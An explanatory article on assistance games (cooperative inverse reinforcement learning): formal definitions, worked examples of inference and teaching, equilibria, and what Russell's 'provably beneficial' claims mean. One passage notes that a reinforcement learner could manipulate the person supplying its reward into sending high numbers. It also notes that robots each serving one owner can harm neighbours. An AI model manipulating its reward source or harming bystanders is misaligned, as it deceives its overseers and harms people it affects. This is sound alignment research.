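# Assistance games in multi-agent interaction: driving, signalling and provably beneficial AI

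## Assistance games and what "provably beneficial" means

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working together. Both players receive the same score, which measures how well things go for the person, but only the person knows what the score depends on. The machine has to infer what she wants from what she does, and act on her behalf while it is still finding out. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) call the machine a robot, whether or not it has a body. They have applied the model to household helpers, cars in traffic, assistants in computer games and the question of whether a machine would let people switch it off.

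*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), from the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the model under the name in its title, which researchers usually shorten to CIRL. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the paper's four authors, later used the plainer name "assistance game" in a book for general readers. He hoped that machines built to play such games could be "provably beneficial", meaning that people could be mathematically proven to be better off with them. How far this can be achieved when many people and many machines share a road or a house depends on what the proofs assume.

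### Fixed objectives and inferred ones

Most AI systems pursue an objective that their designers wrote down beforehand, and people are bad at writing down objectives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat a textbook example of a vacuum-cleaning robot that earns reward each time it cleans up dirt. Its best policy (a rule that maps what a player knows to an action) is to repeatedly dump the dirt back out and clean it up again.

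One alternative is to infer the objective from behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes a record of what someone did and looks for a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, for which that behaviour would have been roughly optimal. Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, so an IRL algorithm either picks one using a further criterion or keeps a probability distribution over all of them.

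IRL alone does not produce a helpful robot, as the coffee example in the 2016 paper shows. A robot that watches its owner in the morning can infer that she wants coffee. If it then adopts the inferred reward function as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself, which is useless to her, and it may compete with her for the coffee. (Copying the goal is fine for a machine that learns aerobatics from a helicopter pilot, because the machine takes over the pilot's own task.) The solution is to give the robot one permanent objective, to maximise *her* reward, and have it use what it infers about coffee only to work out what that objective requires this morning.

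IRL's second flaw, which is harder to repair, is that it treats the person as if she were acting alone. A person who knows that a robot is learning from her often has reason to act differently, to teach it. The Berkeley group therefore moved from a learning algorithm that observes a person to a game with two players.

### The formal definition

A CIRL game has these parts:

- a set of world states, S;
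- a set of actions for the human, A_H, and another for the robot, A_R;
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), which give the chance of each next state s′ after both have acted in state s;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, of which one, θ, holds for the whole game;
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), common to both players;
- a prior P₀(s₀, θ), the probability of each combination of starting state and reward parameter before play begins;
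- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

The game starts with s₀ and θ drawn at random from a prior that both players know. Only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the current state and choose their actions. Both then receive the reward and see each other's action, and the world moves to its next state. They aim to maximise the expected sum of discounted rewards.

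The robot receives the reward but never observes it, because its policy takes only past states and actions as input. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell gives a reason for keeping the reward separate from what the robot observes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine tries to maximise a reward signal, and if a person supplies that signal, the machine can do well by manipulating the person into sending high numbers. In an assistance game, a number the person enters is only evidence about their preferences, so tampering with it would make the robot's own job harder.

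When Russell says that the human "knows" θ, he means only that she acts as if she knew it. People can't write down everything they care about, but they can still act on it, just as they can tell "cat" from "cut" without being able to state the acoustic rule.

The definition also gives the robot in a CIRL game no desires of its own, so only a lack of knowledge can keep it from serving the human well. In the principal-agent problems that economists study, by contrast, a principal such as an employer hires an agent with desires of their own, and the difficulty is giving that agent the right incentives.

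### One round, with numbers

Suppose θ can take two values, "prefers coffee" and "prefers tea". The robot starts with a belief, which is a probability distribution over the values of θ, that puts 30 per cent on coffee. In the first step the person pours herself a cup from one of two flasks while the robot stands idle. The cup is worth 2 to her if it holds her preferred drink and 0 otherwise. In the second step the robot can brew a large pot of coffee, brew a large pot of tea, or do nothing. The right pot is worth 10 to her, the wrong one is worth −10 because of the mess and waste, and doing nothing is worth 0. Let γ be 1, so later rewards count in full.

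How she chooses determines what the robot should infer from the cup. Researchers commonly assume that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that they choose better actions more often, with probability proportional to exp(λ × value). At λ = 0 her choice is random and carries no information, and as λ grows her chance of making a mistake approaches zero. With λ = 1, she is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to pick the preferred flask as the other, so she picks it 88 per cent of the time.

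She pours coffee. A coffee drinker would do this with probability 0.88 and a tea drinker with probability 0.12, and Bayes' rule gives

P(coffee | she poured coffee) = (0.30 × 0.88) / (0.30 × 0.88 + 0.70 × 0.12) ≈ 0.76.

Her one cup of coffee has raised the robot's belief in coffee from 30 to 76 per cent. A pot of coffee now has an expected value of 0.76 × 10 − 0.24 × 10 = 5.2, so the robot brews it. If she had poured tea, the robot's belief in tea would have risen from 70 to about 95 per cent and it would have brewed tea. Its best policy is therefore to brew whatever she poured, which gets the pot right 88 per cent of the time, for an expected gain of 7.6.

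Without the cup as evidence, the robot would brew tea for everyone, with an expected gain of 0.70 × 10 − 0.30 × 10 = 4. Its uncertainty would then make no difference to what it does, because it would act exactly like a machine whose fixed objective was the average of the two reward functions. Russell (2022) says in *If We Succeed* that uncertainty about the objective changes behaviour only when further evidence about it can arrive. In an assistance game, that evidence comes from the person's actions.

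The noise term also matters. In the same essay, Russell gives the example of a chess player who loses. A machine that took every human move to be perfectly rational would conclude that the player had wanted to lose. The exponential formula allows for mistakes, but it distributes them in one mathematical pattern and does not represent their causes, such as limited time, limited foresight and habit. Russell thinks the machine would need a model of how people actually think.

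### Best responses and equilibria

"Brew whatever she poured" is the robot's *best response* to her noisy policy, the policy that earns the most when the other player's policy is held fixed. But her noisy policy is not a best response to the robot's. If she always poured the drink she preferred, the robot would always brew the right pot, and she would collect 2 + 10 = 12 every time. This policy and the robot's form an *equilibrium*, a joint policy in which each player's part is a best response to the other's.

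Another stable arrangement is for her always to pour the drink she does *not* want and for the robot always to brew the opposite of what she poured. She gets 0 for the cup and 10 for the pot. If she alone goes back to pouring what she likes, she gets 2 for the cup but loses 10 on the pot. If the robot alone changes, the pot is wrong. Neither can do better by changing alone, although the arrangement is worth only 10. If her own cup were worth nothing either way, the two arrangements would be equally good, and a new robot could not tell from the payoffs which one she was using. A *convention* is one of several equally good ways of coordinating that works only if everybody uses the same one.

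Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They distinguish computing an optimal joint policy, the best available pair of policies, from "solving" the game in practice, where a robot has to act with a person whose policy nobody has settled in advance. In a footnote, they leave the case of several optimal pairs to future work.

### Why the robot's belief is enough

The main structural result of the 2016 paper is that the best pair of policies is much easier to compute in a CIRL game than in cooperative games where both players have hidden information. In those games, each player's policy may depend on the whole history of play and has to allow for what the other might know. They belong to a class of problems called decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes, for which general algorithms need time that grows doubly exponentially. CIRL games are easier because the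 only private information is θ, which the human learns at the start.

The argument uses an imaginary coordinator who, like both players, sees the states and actions, but who does not see θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a set of rules, such as "if you prefer coffee, do this; if you prefer tea, do that". The human follows the rule that matches her preference. The coordinator is then a single agent planning with one unknown quantity, which is a standard problem called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Its hidden state is a pair (s, θ), so it has |S| × |Θ| possible values, however long the history.

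A coordinator needs to remember only the current world state and the probabilities over θ, because any two histories that agree on both leave it with the same decision problem. Hence there is an optimal joint policy in which the robot's action depends only on the current state and its belief about θ, while the human's action depends on these and her own θ. In the kitchen, the robot need not remember which cups the human poured on which days, because a summary such as "76 per cent coffee" is enough.

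Two problems remain. First, the number of rulebooks the coordinator must choose among grows exponentially with the number of possible values of θ. With two human actions, two values give four rulebooks and ten values give 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Second, and more seriously, the robot can infer a probability from a poured cup only if it knows which rulebook the person is following. The optimal pair is what the two could achieve if they agreed on everything before the person learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it "clearly infeasible in reality" to program both actors in this way. People have no agreed rulebook with the robot, so a theorem about the optimal pair applies only to partners who have already solved their coordination problem.

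### Russell's three principles

Russell derives the approach from three principles for designing machines. *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* states that the machine's only purpose is to maximise the realisation of human values, that it is at first uncertain what those values are, and that it can learn about them by observing people's choices. In the game, these principles correspond respectively to the common reward, the prior over θ and the update after each human action.

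*Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) uses the word "preferences" where the earlier paper used "values", and Russell means it very broadly. In the 2022 essay, preferences range over "lotteries over complete futures", or gambles on how the whole of the future turns out, and the behaviour that gives evidence of them includes commands, requests, permissions, inaction and even social structures. The kitchen example has only two possible preferences and one kind of evidence, but the principles are meant to hold for this full range too, for which nobody has yet written down a suitable Θ.

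### What a proof of benefit would prove

Russell states the central claim most directly in the paper that has the phrase as its title. In some cases, he writes, one can show that the human's expected reward is higher when the robot is available, "regardless of what the human's actual reward function is". He cites an analysis of a robot with an off switch, in which the robot gains from letting a person overrule it. Such a claim consists of a theorem, a set of assumptions, and a comparison with the world in which the machine is absent. In symbols, for every θ that the theorem covers,

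V(θ, with the robot) ≥ V(θ, without the robot),

where V is the person's expected sum of discounted rewards.

Most of the claim's strength comes from the words "for every θ". A weaker claim would be that the robot helps *on average*, with the average taken over its own prior. Any robot that maximises expected reward and can harmlessly do nothing meets that standard, because its expected reward under its prior is never below zero. The robot that brews tea for everyone meets it, with an average gain of 4, but leaves every coffee drinker 10 worse off. The robot that brews whatever she poured also meets the stricter standard, since its expected gain is 7.6 for both coffee drinkers and tea drinkers.

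It passes because its prior was reasonable. If the robot had started with only a 5 per cent probability on coffee, one cup of coffee would have raised that to 28 per cent and it would still have brewed tea. A second cup would have raised it to 74 per cent. If it had started at zero, no number of cups would have changed that. *If We Succeed* includes this condition in its version of the claim, which is that under certain assumptions about the "support and bias" of the prior (which values of θ it allows and how it weights them), a robot that solves an assistance game has nonnegative value to humans. A machine that never did anything would also meet this standard. Russell cites the 2016 paper for the result, but the three theorems in that paper's main text instead cover the reduction to a POMDP, how a robot should act once its teacher has left, and the cost of teaching by expert demonstration.

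*Human Compatible* sets a more demanding target. Russell sketches the kind of theorem he would eventually like to have: with very high probability, the machine's behaviour comes very close in value to the best that any machine with the same computing power and physical abilities could achieve, however intelligent its components become. This compares the machine with the best possible machine rather than with having no machine, so a robot could easily meet the earlier standard and fall far short of this one. Cheng's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium*, which reports on a talk Russell gave in February 2025, uses the phrase more loosely still. It explains provably beneficial systems as ones "whose actions can be bounded and controlled using mathematical guarantees", and a system could meet that description without benefiting anyone.

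Russell claims less than the phrase "provably beneficial" suggests. He calls it "an aspiration rather than a promise" and says that researchers are a long way from any such theorem for really intelligent machines in the real world. He compares them with structural engineers, who prove things about perfectly rigid beams. No beam is perfectly rigid, but engineers have long experience of when the difference matters. AI researchers have very little such experience, and Russell thinks the usual assumption of a rational human is probably much further from the truth than the rigid beam. He reports that the insights survive some randomness in human behaviour, like that in the kitchen example, but says it is far from clear what happens with the other complexities of real people.

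### More than one agent

*Human Compatible* concentrates on one human and one robot, and Russell suggests that the reader may think of them as standing for all of humanity and all machines. This is a convenient way to begin, but it hides most of what makes a world with many humans and machines difficult, because "more than one agent" can mean four different things.

An assistance game already has two agents, the human and the robot. Their interests coincide by definition, but they can still fail each other, as the backward code in the kitchen example shows. This can happen if they follow different conventions or if the robot misjudges how the human chooses.

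A robot can be beneficial in the sense of the inequality above and still harm bystanders, the people it affects but does not serve. Suppose a robot clears the snow from its owner's drive by throwing it over the fence. The clear drive gives the owner a reward of 3, and the extra snow gives the neighbour a reward of −4. The robot still counts as beneficial because V includes only the owner's reward. The neighbour's loss affects V only if the owner cares about it, and in this example she would have to weigh it at more than three quarters of its size for the robot to stop.

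A robot may also have several principals, people whose objectives it is meant to serve. If it works for both households and adds up their rewards with equal weight, it leaves the snow alone, since 3 − 4 is negative. But it no longer has a single θ to learn, someone must decide how to compare one person's gain with another's loss, and each household has a motive to exaggerate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a robot for a group with competing objectives as an interesting extension, and Russell still listed the question as an open problem in 2022.

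The last possibility is several robots with different principals. Suppose two households each have their own snow-clearing robot. Each robot makes its owner better off by 3 whatever the other robot does, so each could be proved beneficial separately. But when both robots work, each owner gains 3 from their own robot and loses 4 because of the other, leaving both worse off than if neither had a robot. The owner and robot in each household share a payoff, as the definition of an assistance game requires, but the definition doesn't cover the interaction between households. Cars that each serve their own passengers are in the same position when they meet at junctions.

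## Paperclips and staples: why a person would teach the robot

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a person acts as if the robot were not there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues test that assumption with a small game about office supplies. In the game, the person sometimes does better by making an item she wants slightly less than another, because of what the robot learns from her choice.

### Two items, then a batch

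A person needs paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. At θ = 0 she cares only about staples, at θ = 1 only about paperclips, and at θ = 0.5 she values them equally. The robot starts with a uniform prior, so it considers every value of θ equally likely.

The person moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot sees what she made and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Both players receive the value of everything made. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an apprenticeship game because the person acts in a learning phase and the robot then works without her in a deployment phase.

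The robot's problem is easier than the person's because the value of a batch is linear in θ, so only the mean of the robot's belief about θ matters. If that mean is m, 90 staples have an expected value of 90(1 − m), 50 of each item are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 90m. The robot should make 50 of each if m lies between 4/9 and 5/9, and otherwise 90 of whichever item the person seems to prefer. The paper proves more generally that once the person has stopped providing evidence, the robot does best to act as if the mean of its belief were the true value of θ.

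The value of m depends on how the robot thinks she chose. Suppose she ignores the robot and makes whatever is worth most to her, a policy the paper calls *demonstration by expert*. Two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), one of each is worth 1, and two paperclips are worth 2θ. She makes two staples when θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips when it is above. One of each is never the single best option, though it ties with the other two when θ is exactly 0.5.

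If the robot expects an expert and sees the person make two staples, it infers that θ is between 0 and 0.5. The mean is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. By the same reasoning, it responds to two paperclips by making 90 paperclips. One of each can only mean θ = 0.5, so the robot makes 50 of each. This is inverse reinforcement learning, and it is the robot's best response to an expert.

Now suppose she knows how the robot will respond. Her two items decide the whole batch:

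| She makes | The robot adds | Total value | Total at θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) | 46.92 |
| One of each | 50 of each | 51 | 51 |
| Two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ | 45.08 |

Making one of each is better than making two staples when 51 > 92(1 − θ), or θ > 41/92 (about 0.446). It is better than making two paperclips when θ < 51/92 (about 0.554). She should therefore make one of each when θ is between these thresholds. At θ = 0.49, an expert would make two staples, which are worth 1.02 to her, because one of each is worth only 1. Making one of each loses her 0.02 immediately but raises the total from 46.92 to 51.

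The robot has no reason to change its policy in reply. Two staples now imply that θ is below 41/92, with a mean of about 0.22, so 90 staples are still best. One of each now implies that θ is between the thresholds, but its mean is still 0.5, so 50 of each are still best. The two policies are therefore an equilibrium. Hadfield-Menell (2021) calls such a pair a *pedagogic equilibrium* in his doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*.

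Teaching raises the average total very little here. With expert demonstrations, the average is 92 × 3/4 = 69. Teaching changes the total only when θ falls between the thresholds, which happens with probability 10/92, or about 11 per cent. The gain there rises from 0 at either edge to 5 in the middle, an average of 2.5. Over all values of θ, the average gain is 10/92 × 2.5 = 25/92, or about 0.27, compared with the total of 69.

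There was little more to gain, though, because the robot was already making the right batch for most people. Even if the robot knew θ exactly, the expert's 69 would rise by only 5/18, or about 0.28. With her three possible messages, she can capture 98 per cent of that gain.

### Why experts make poor teachers

Write π^E for the expert's policy and br(π) for the best response to a policy π. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there are apprenticeship games in which

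br(br(π^E)) ≠ π^E.

Even if a robot responds perfectly to an expert, behaving like an expert may not be the best way to deal with that robot. The office-supply game proves this theorem, since one counterexample is enough. The theorem does not establish how common such games are or how much teaching helps in them.

Teaching can be worth far more than 0.27 on 69. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a simulated cooking task in which a human and a robot must prepare the right recipe. When the robot assumed that the simulated human was perfectly rational and not teaching, the pair succeeded every time if she did teach and about 70 per cent of the time if she didn't.

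The theorem complicates the design of robots that learn from demonstrations. The learning algorithm assumes that the user behaves like an expert, but a user who understands the algorithm has a reason not to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to choose demonstrations that help the robot learn quickly, even if those demonstrations earn less reward. They add that wrong assumptions about users are notorious for exposing software bugs, and cite an investigation of accidents with the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine.

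The wrong assumption happens to be harmless in the office-supply game. When the person makes one of each, a robot that expects an expert concludes that θ is exactly 0.5. Almost everyone who would send that signal has a different θ, but the robot still makes the right batch. If it later faced a task in which θ = 0.46 and θ = 0.54 called for different actions, its false certainty could lead it to choose the wrong one for her. Designers could instead build a robot that expects to be taught, but Milli and Dragan (2019) proved in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that wrongly expecting a teacher is worse than failing to expect one.

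### An algorithm for instructive demonstrations

The office-supply game is small enough to solve by checking every possibility. For larger problems, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose a shortcut that works when the reward is a sum of *features*, weighted by θ. Features are measurable properties of a state, such as closeness to a landmark. Adding up each feature along a path gives the path's *feature counts*, and two policies with the same expected counts earn the same expected reward whatever the weights are. A robot that expects an expert demonstration therefore does best by reproducing its feature counts when it later acts alone.

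So the person should show it counts that are worth reproducing. The algorithm first computes φ_θ, the counts that the robot would expect to see on average from somebody with her true θ. It then picks the single path τ, with counts φ(τ), that maximises

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

The first term is the path's reward during the demonstration. The second is a penalty, weighted by η, for differing from the target counts.

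Suppose a demonstration lasts ten steps, and each step is worth 1 beside landmark A and 0.8 beside landmark B. The robot allows for some noise, so it expects a person with these preferences to spend six steps at A and four at B on average. An expert who spends all ten steps at A earns 10, but her squared distance from that target is 4² + 4² = 32. A teacher who spends five steps at A, two walking and three at B earns 7.4, with a squared distance of 2. The algorithm scores each path by its reward minus η times the squared distance. At η = 0.1, the expert's path scores 6.8 and the teacher's scores 7.2, so the algorithm chooses the teacher's path. At η = 0.05, the scores are 8.4 and 7.3, so it chooses the expert's.

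Squared distance stands in for *regret*, the reward that the robot loses by acting on its inferred θ instead of the true one. Regret is what matters, but it would take too long to compute for every candidate path.

### The grid experiment

The researchers tried the algorithm on a simulated grid. In the first half of each game, the human steered the robot, starting from the middle of the map, while it learned. In the second half, the robot started at a random place and steered itself. Each map had 3 or 10 features, each strongest at one point and fading with distance, and both players knew where those points were. The researchers drew 500 random sets of weights between −1 and 1 for each number of features and tried both kinds of demonstration on every set. The robot learned by maximum-entropy IRL, a standard algorithm that assumes a noisily rational demonstrator.

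Besides regret, they measured how far the robot's inferred rewards were from the true ones. They also measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the behaviour that each set of rewards would produce, which is zero when the two behaviours are identical. Hadfield-Menell gives the averages in his thesis, and lower is better on all three measures:

| Measure | 3 features, expert | 3 features, instructive | 10 features, expert | 10 features, instructive |
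|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| KL divergence | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Distance between rewards | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

Instructive demonstrations removed 98 per cent of the regret with 3 features and 73 per cent with 10. One of the paper's illustrations suggests why. The expert goes straight to the spot with the highest reward and stays there, so the robot learns little except where that spot is. The instructive path visits both areas of high reward. But with 10 features, the robot's estimate of the rewards themselves barely improved. A single short path probably can't reveal all ten weights, but it can reveal enough of them for the robot to act much better.

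A second experiment varied λ, which here describes how rational the robot *expects* the human to be. Regret was lowest at intermediate values. At λ = 0 the robot treats every demonstration as random and learns nothing. At very high λ it expects a perfect path, but many sets of weights share the same perfect path, just as a perfect expert makes two staples at both θ = 0.1 and θ = 0.49. If the robot expects moderate noise, it expects different counts for different weights, so the teacher can aim for the counts that match the true weights. Expecting some noise therefore helps the robot even when the teacher makes no mistakes.

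The "human" in both experiments was a program that was given θ as a list of numbers and the robot's learning algorithm. The statistical results (p < 0.0001 on every measure) show only that the advantage holds across randomly drawn rewards, and are not evidence that a person would find such a path or want to take it.

### Whether people teach like this

There is some evidence that people do. In *Showing versus Doing*, a study first presented in 2016, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 60 online participants each. They asked some participants to do a task and others to show it to a partner. In the first experiment, participants walked to one of three goals on a grid. Those who were showing the task chose the route that best distinguished their goal from the others in 1.82 of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.05 for those who were just doing it.

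The second experiment was closer to the simulated grid. Tiles came in three colours, each either safe or carrying a 2-point penalty, and the participants knew which was which. People doing the task walked efficiently to the goal. People showing it took detours across the safe colours and even looped back and forth over them, revisiting tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for people doing the task. A standard IRL algorithm, which assumes that nobody is teaching it, recovered the true rewards better from the paths of people showing the task.

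This supports the prediction that people will break the expert assumption and that the robot will benefit. But the participants thought they were teaching another person, and their detours took time without losing them any reward, because safe tiles carried no penalty. The two groups earned about the same. Ho and colleagues did not test whether people would give up reward to inform a machine, as the person at θ = 0.49 does.

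The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that in complicated robot tasks, people may find it easier to give a near-optimal demonstration than to teach optimally, because optimal teaching requires thinking about how the robot learns as well as about the task.

People often misjudge whether a robot is learning from them. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some of them, the robot's scripted movements and gaze were enough to make people exaggerate their demonstrations and adjust their timing, even though the robot was not learning and the extra effort achieved nothing.

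Designers can make the teacher's job easier by telling her what the robot is missing. In a user study, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) asked participants to focus their demonstrations on only what the robot did not understand, and one version of the instructions referred them to the robot's own account of what it was missing. The instructions ask openly for the kind of teaching that the office-supply game predicts, and the robot's account means people no longer have to guess what it knows.

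### When teaching needs an agreement

In the office-supply game, the two players can find the best pair of strategies without discussing it, though this depends on the numbers used in the game. The robot plans for a person who acts as an expert, the person adapts to that plan, and neither then needs to change strategy.

Suppose the robot could make 70 of each instead of 50. If it expects the person to act as an expert and sees two staples, its mean for θ is still 0.25, so 90 staples have an expected value of 67.5 and it prefers to make 70 of each. It does the same after two paperclips. Since her choice won't influence the robot, she may as well do what an expert does and make what she likes best. This is an equilibrium without teaching, and its average total value is 71.5.

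They could do better if she made two of the same item only when she strongly preferred it (θ below 21/92 or above 71/92), and the robot treated this as a request for 90 more. The average total would then be about 75.8. But if she alone switches to this policy, the robot still makes 70 of each and she loses a little. If the robot alone switches, it makes 90 staples for many people who would prefer 70 of each.

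The person and the robot would have to agree beforehand to reach the better arrangement, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. But they suggest that computed solutions might help train people to teach better.

In an interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell said that one should think about equilibria in these games "carefully". He thinks they are mainly useful for finding limits. If even a perfectly coordinated pair would leave the robot ignorant of something important, the person and the robot need more interaction before anyone deploys the robot.

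He also warned against relying on clever codes. A person in a maze could encode her whole reward function in her steps, using them as binary digits, and so tell the robot far more than a demonstration could. But if the robot decoded the steps wrongly, there would be no limit to how badly it might behave. An ordinary demonstration carries less information, but it works as long as people do roughly what they want. Making one of each at θ = 0.49 is safe in this way, because even a robot not designed to recognise teaching will infer that she values both.

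## Building a shape together: how a robot reads hints

In the office-supply game, a robot that expected no teaching still made the right batch for a person who taught it. In other games, a robot that makes the same assumption can leave the person with no move that gets her what she wants. *One Step to Alignment* (Lazarski, 2026), a senior thesis at Princeton University, proves that if a robot treats the person as acting alone, there is a limit to how much it can learn from one of her moves, however rational she is. If she teaches and the robot expects her to, a single move can reveal her goal. A game with four building blocks shows why.

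### Two shapes and four levels of reasoning

A person and a robot have stacked one block on another. Each will add one more block, either on top of the stack or at its side. She wants a square or an L, and the robot doesn't know which. The square needs both new blocks at the side, one above the other, and the L needs one at the side and one on top. Each block that fits her shape earns 1 and each block that doesn't costs 1. The total depends on both moves:

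| Her block | Robot's block | Total if she wants the square | Total if she wants the L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | 2 | 0 |
| Side | Top | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Side | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Top | −2 | 0 |

She moves first, and the robot sees her move before making its own. Let b be the robot's prior belief that she wants the square. The robot's best move depends on how it thinks she chose, and her best move depends on how the robot will respond. One can break this circularity by first assuming that she ignores the robot, then working out each player's best response to the other's latest strategy in turn.

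The person who ignores the robot plans as if she had to place both blocks herself. If she wants the square, she has to start at the side. If she wants the L, she can start with either block, so she chooses each half the time.

A *literal robot* assumes that she really does choose like this. When it sees her put a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

P(square | side) = b / (b + (1 − b) × ½) = 2b / (1 + b).

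With b = 0.2, this is one third. The robot expects a total of 2 × ⅓ ≈ 0.67 if it also builds at the side and 2 × ⅔ ≈ 1.33 if it builds on top, so it builds on top and completes an L. If she had put her block on top, the robot would have been certain that she wanted the L and would have completed it with a block at the side. A person who wants the square therefore gets an L whatever she does. She would be better off without the robot, because her own block at the side would earn 1 and the robot's wrong block reduces the total to 0.

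A block at the side is weak evidence for the square because people who want the L also start there half the time. The move is only twice as likely if she wants the square as if she wants the L, so it only doubles the odds, from 1:4 to 1:2. Two more hints as strong as the first would bring the odds to 2:1 in favour of the square, but the shape would be finished by then. The formula assumes that she never makes mistakes, and if she sometimes did, the evidence would be even weaker. More generally, suppose her true goal leaves her k equally good moves and a rival goal leaves her m. A move that is good for both goals multiplies the odds in favour of the true one by at most m/k.

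A *pedagogic human* chooses her move with the literal robot's response in mind. If that robot never makes mistakes, this doesn't help her when b = 0.2, because both of her moves lead to an L. The two are stuck in a poor equilibrium. The way out is for her to assume that the robot is noisily rational. With λ = 1, it would follow a block at the side with another at the side 34 per cent of the time, and a block on top with another on top 12 per cent of the time. Her expected totals are then:

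| She wants | If she builds at the side | If she builds on top |
|---|---|---|
| The square | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| The L | 1.32 | 1.76 |

She now has a reason to build at the side if she wants the square and on top if she wants the L.

A *pragmatic robot* expects her to reason this way. When it sees a block at the side, its belief that she wants the square rises from 20 to 100 per cent. When it sees a block on top, it concludes that she wants the L. In this game it adds a block at the side either way, so her own block decides the shape, and she gets the full 2 whichever shape she wants.

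### When one round of reasoning is enough

In general, this one round of reasoning gives the best possible pair of policies if the game meets two conditions. First, each goal must have its own signalling action, so that a move that is best for a pedagogic human with one goal is never best for a pedagogic human with another. Second, after the signal, the pair must still be able to earn as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

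The proof starts from the first condition, which means that a pragmatic robot knows the goal as soon as it sees the signal and can then act as a fully informed robot would. The second condition means that the two players then earn as much reward as a fully informed pair could. No other pair of policies can earn more, so neither player can gain by changing policy, and their policies form an optimal equilibrium.

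Lazarski also gives a practical method for computing such policies. Once the values for a fully informed robot are known, checking the two conditions takes time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions. With ten goals and five actions for each player, that is 250 combinations. The coordinator described earlier would have to consider 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, rulebooks for the human alone.

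Many games don't meet these conditions. The office-supply game fails both, because θ has infinitely many possible values while the person has only three actions, and she gives up 0.02 in reward by making one of each item when θ = 0.49.

The theorem also takes the limit in which both players become perfectly rational. Suppose instead that the person in the block game compares the totals in the table above but chooses noisily. If her λ is 5, a block at the side raises a pragmatic robot's belief in the square from 20 to 71 per cent, which is enough for it to build the square. If her λ is 1, the belief reaches only 31 per cent, slightly less than the literal robot's limit of one third. She also has less reason to signal if she imagines a robot that makes fewer mistakes. With λ = 10 for the imagined robot, her two moves differ in value by less than 0.003, a difference few people would notice.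 The theorem proves that a good code exists and that a computer can find it quickly, but not that people would use it.

### Cooking with a robot that expects to be taught

Before this theorem, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in 2016 that a person may do better by teaching, but their optimal pair of strategies assumed perfect rationality and prior agreement between human and robot. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) replaced the perfectly rational human with a noisily rational one, borrowing from psychologists' models of how people teach each other.

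Let Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ) be the total that the pair can expect from state s if the robot's belief is b, the two take actions a_H and a_R, and the person's goal is θ. Two equations describe how she chooses and how the robot learns:

P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(λ Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ)),

b′(θ) ∝ P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) × b(θ).

Here b′ is the robot's belief after her action. The equations are circular, because Q depends on what the robot will believe next, which depends on how she chooses, which depends on Q. Fisac and colleagues look for a *fixed point*, a set of values that satisfies both equations, and work backwards from the last turn. She teaches only to the extent that a better-informed robot will be more useful to her. The model assumes that she sees the robot's action before choosing her own and can work out what the robot currently believes.

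They tried this in a simulated kitchen. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach. Salad needs chopped tomatoes, chopped spinach and toasted bread. The person and the robot can both chop and slice, but only the robot can purée and toast. In one example, the person wants soup, but the robot starts out believing she wants salad. On her second turn she waits. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it switches to soup. A literal robot sees the same actions and fails to work out what she wants.

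With four possible recipes and a robot that began with no idea which one she wanted, the pairs made the right dish this often:

| The human's rationality | Not teaching, literal robot | Teaching, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| λ = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| λ = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The gain at λ = 5 is impressive, but we can't credit it to the robot alone, because the human also changes between the columns.

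There may also be more than one fixed point, as with the backward code for coffee and tea. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, pressing a red button can ask for a red object or a blue one, depending on how the robot reads it. People tend to settle on the convention that seems most obvious, and a robot would need to recognise which one that is. The block game avoids this problem because the reverse code can't work. A block on top never belongs in the square, so using it to ask for the square would spoil the shape.

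These methods were slow at first. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* made them much faster by dropping the search through rulebooks. The human knows θ, so once the robot has a plan for responding to each thing she might do, a program can compute her best action for each θ directly. The program then searches only over the robot's actions. This also works if the human makes mistakes, as long as the probability of each action depends only on the values of her options.

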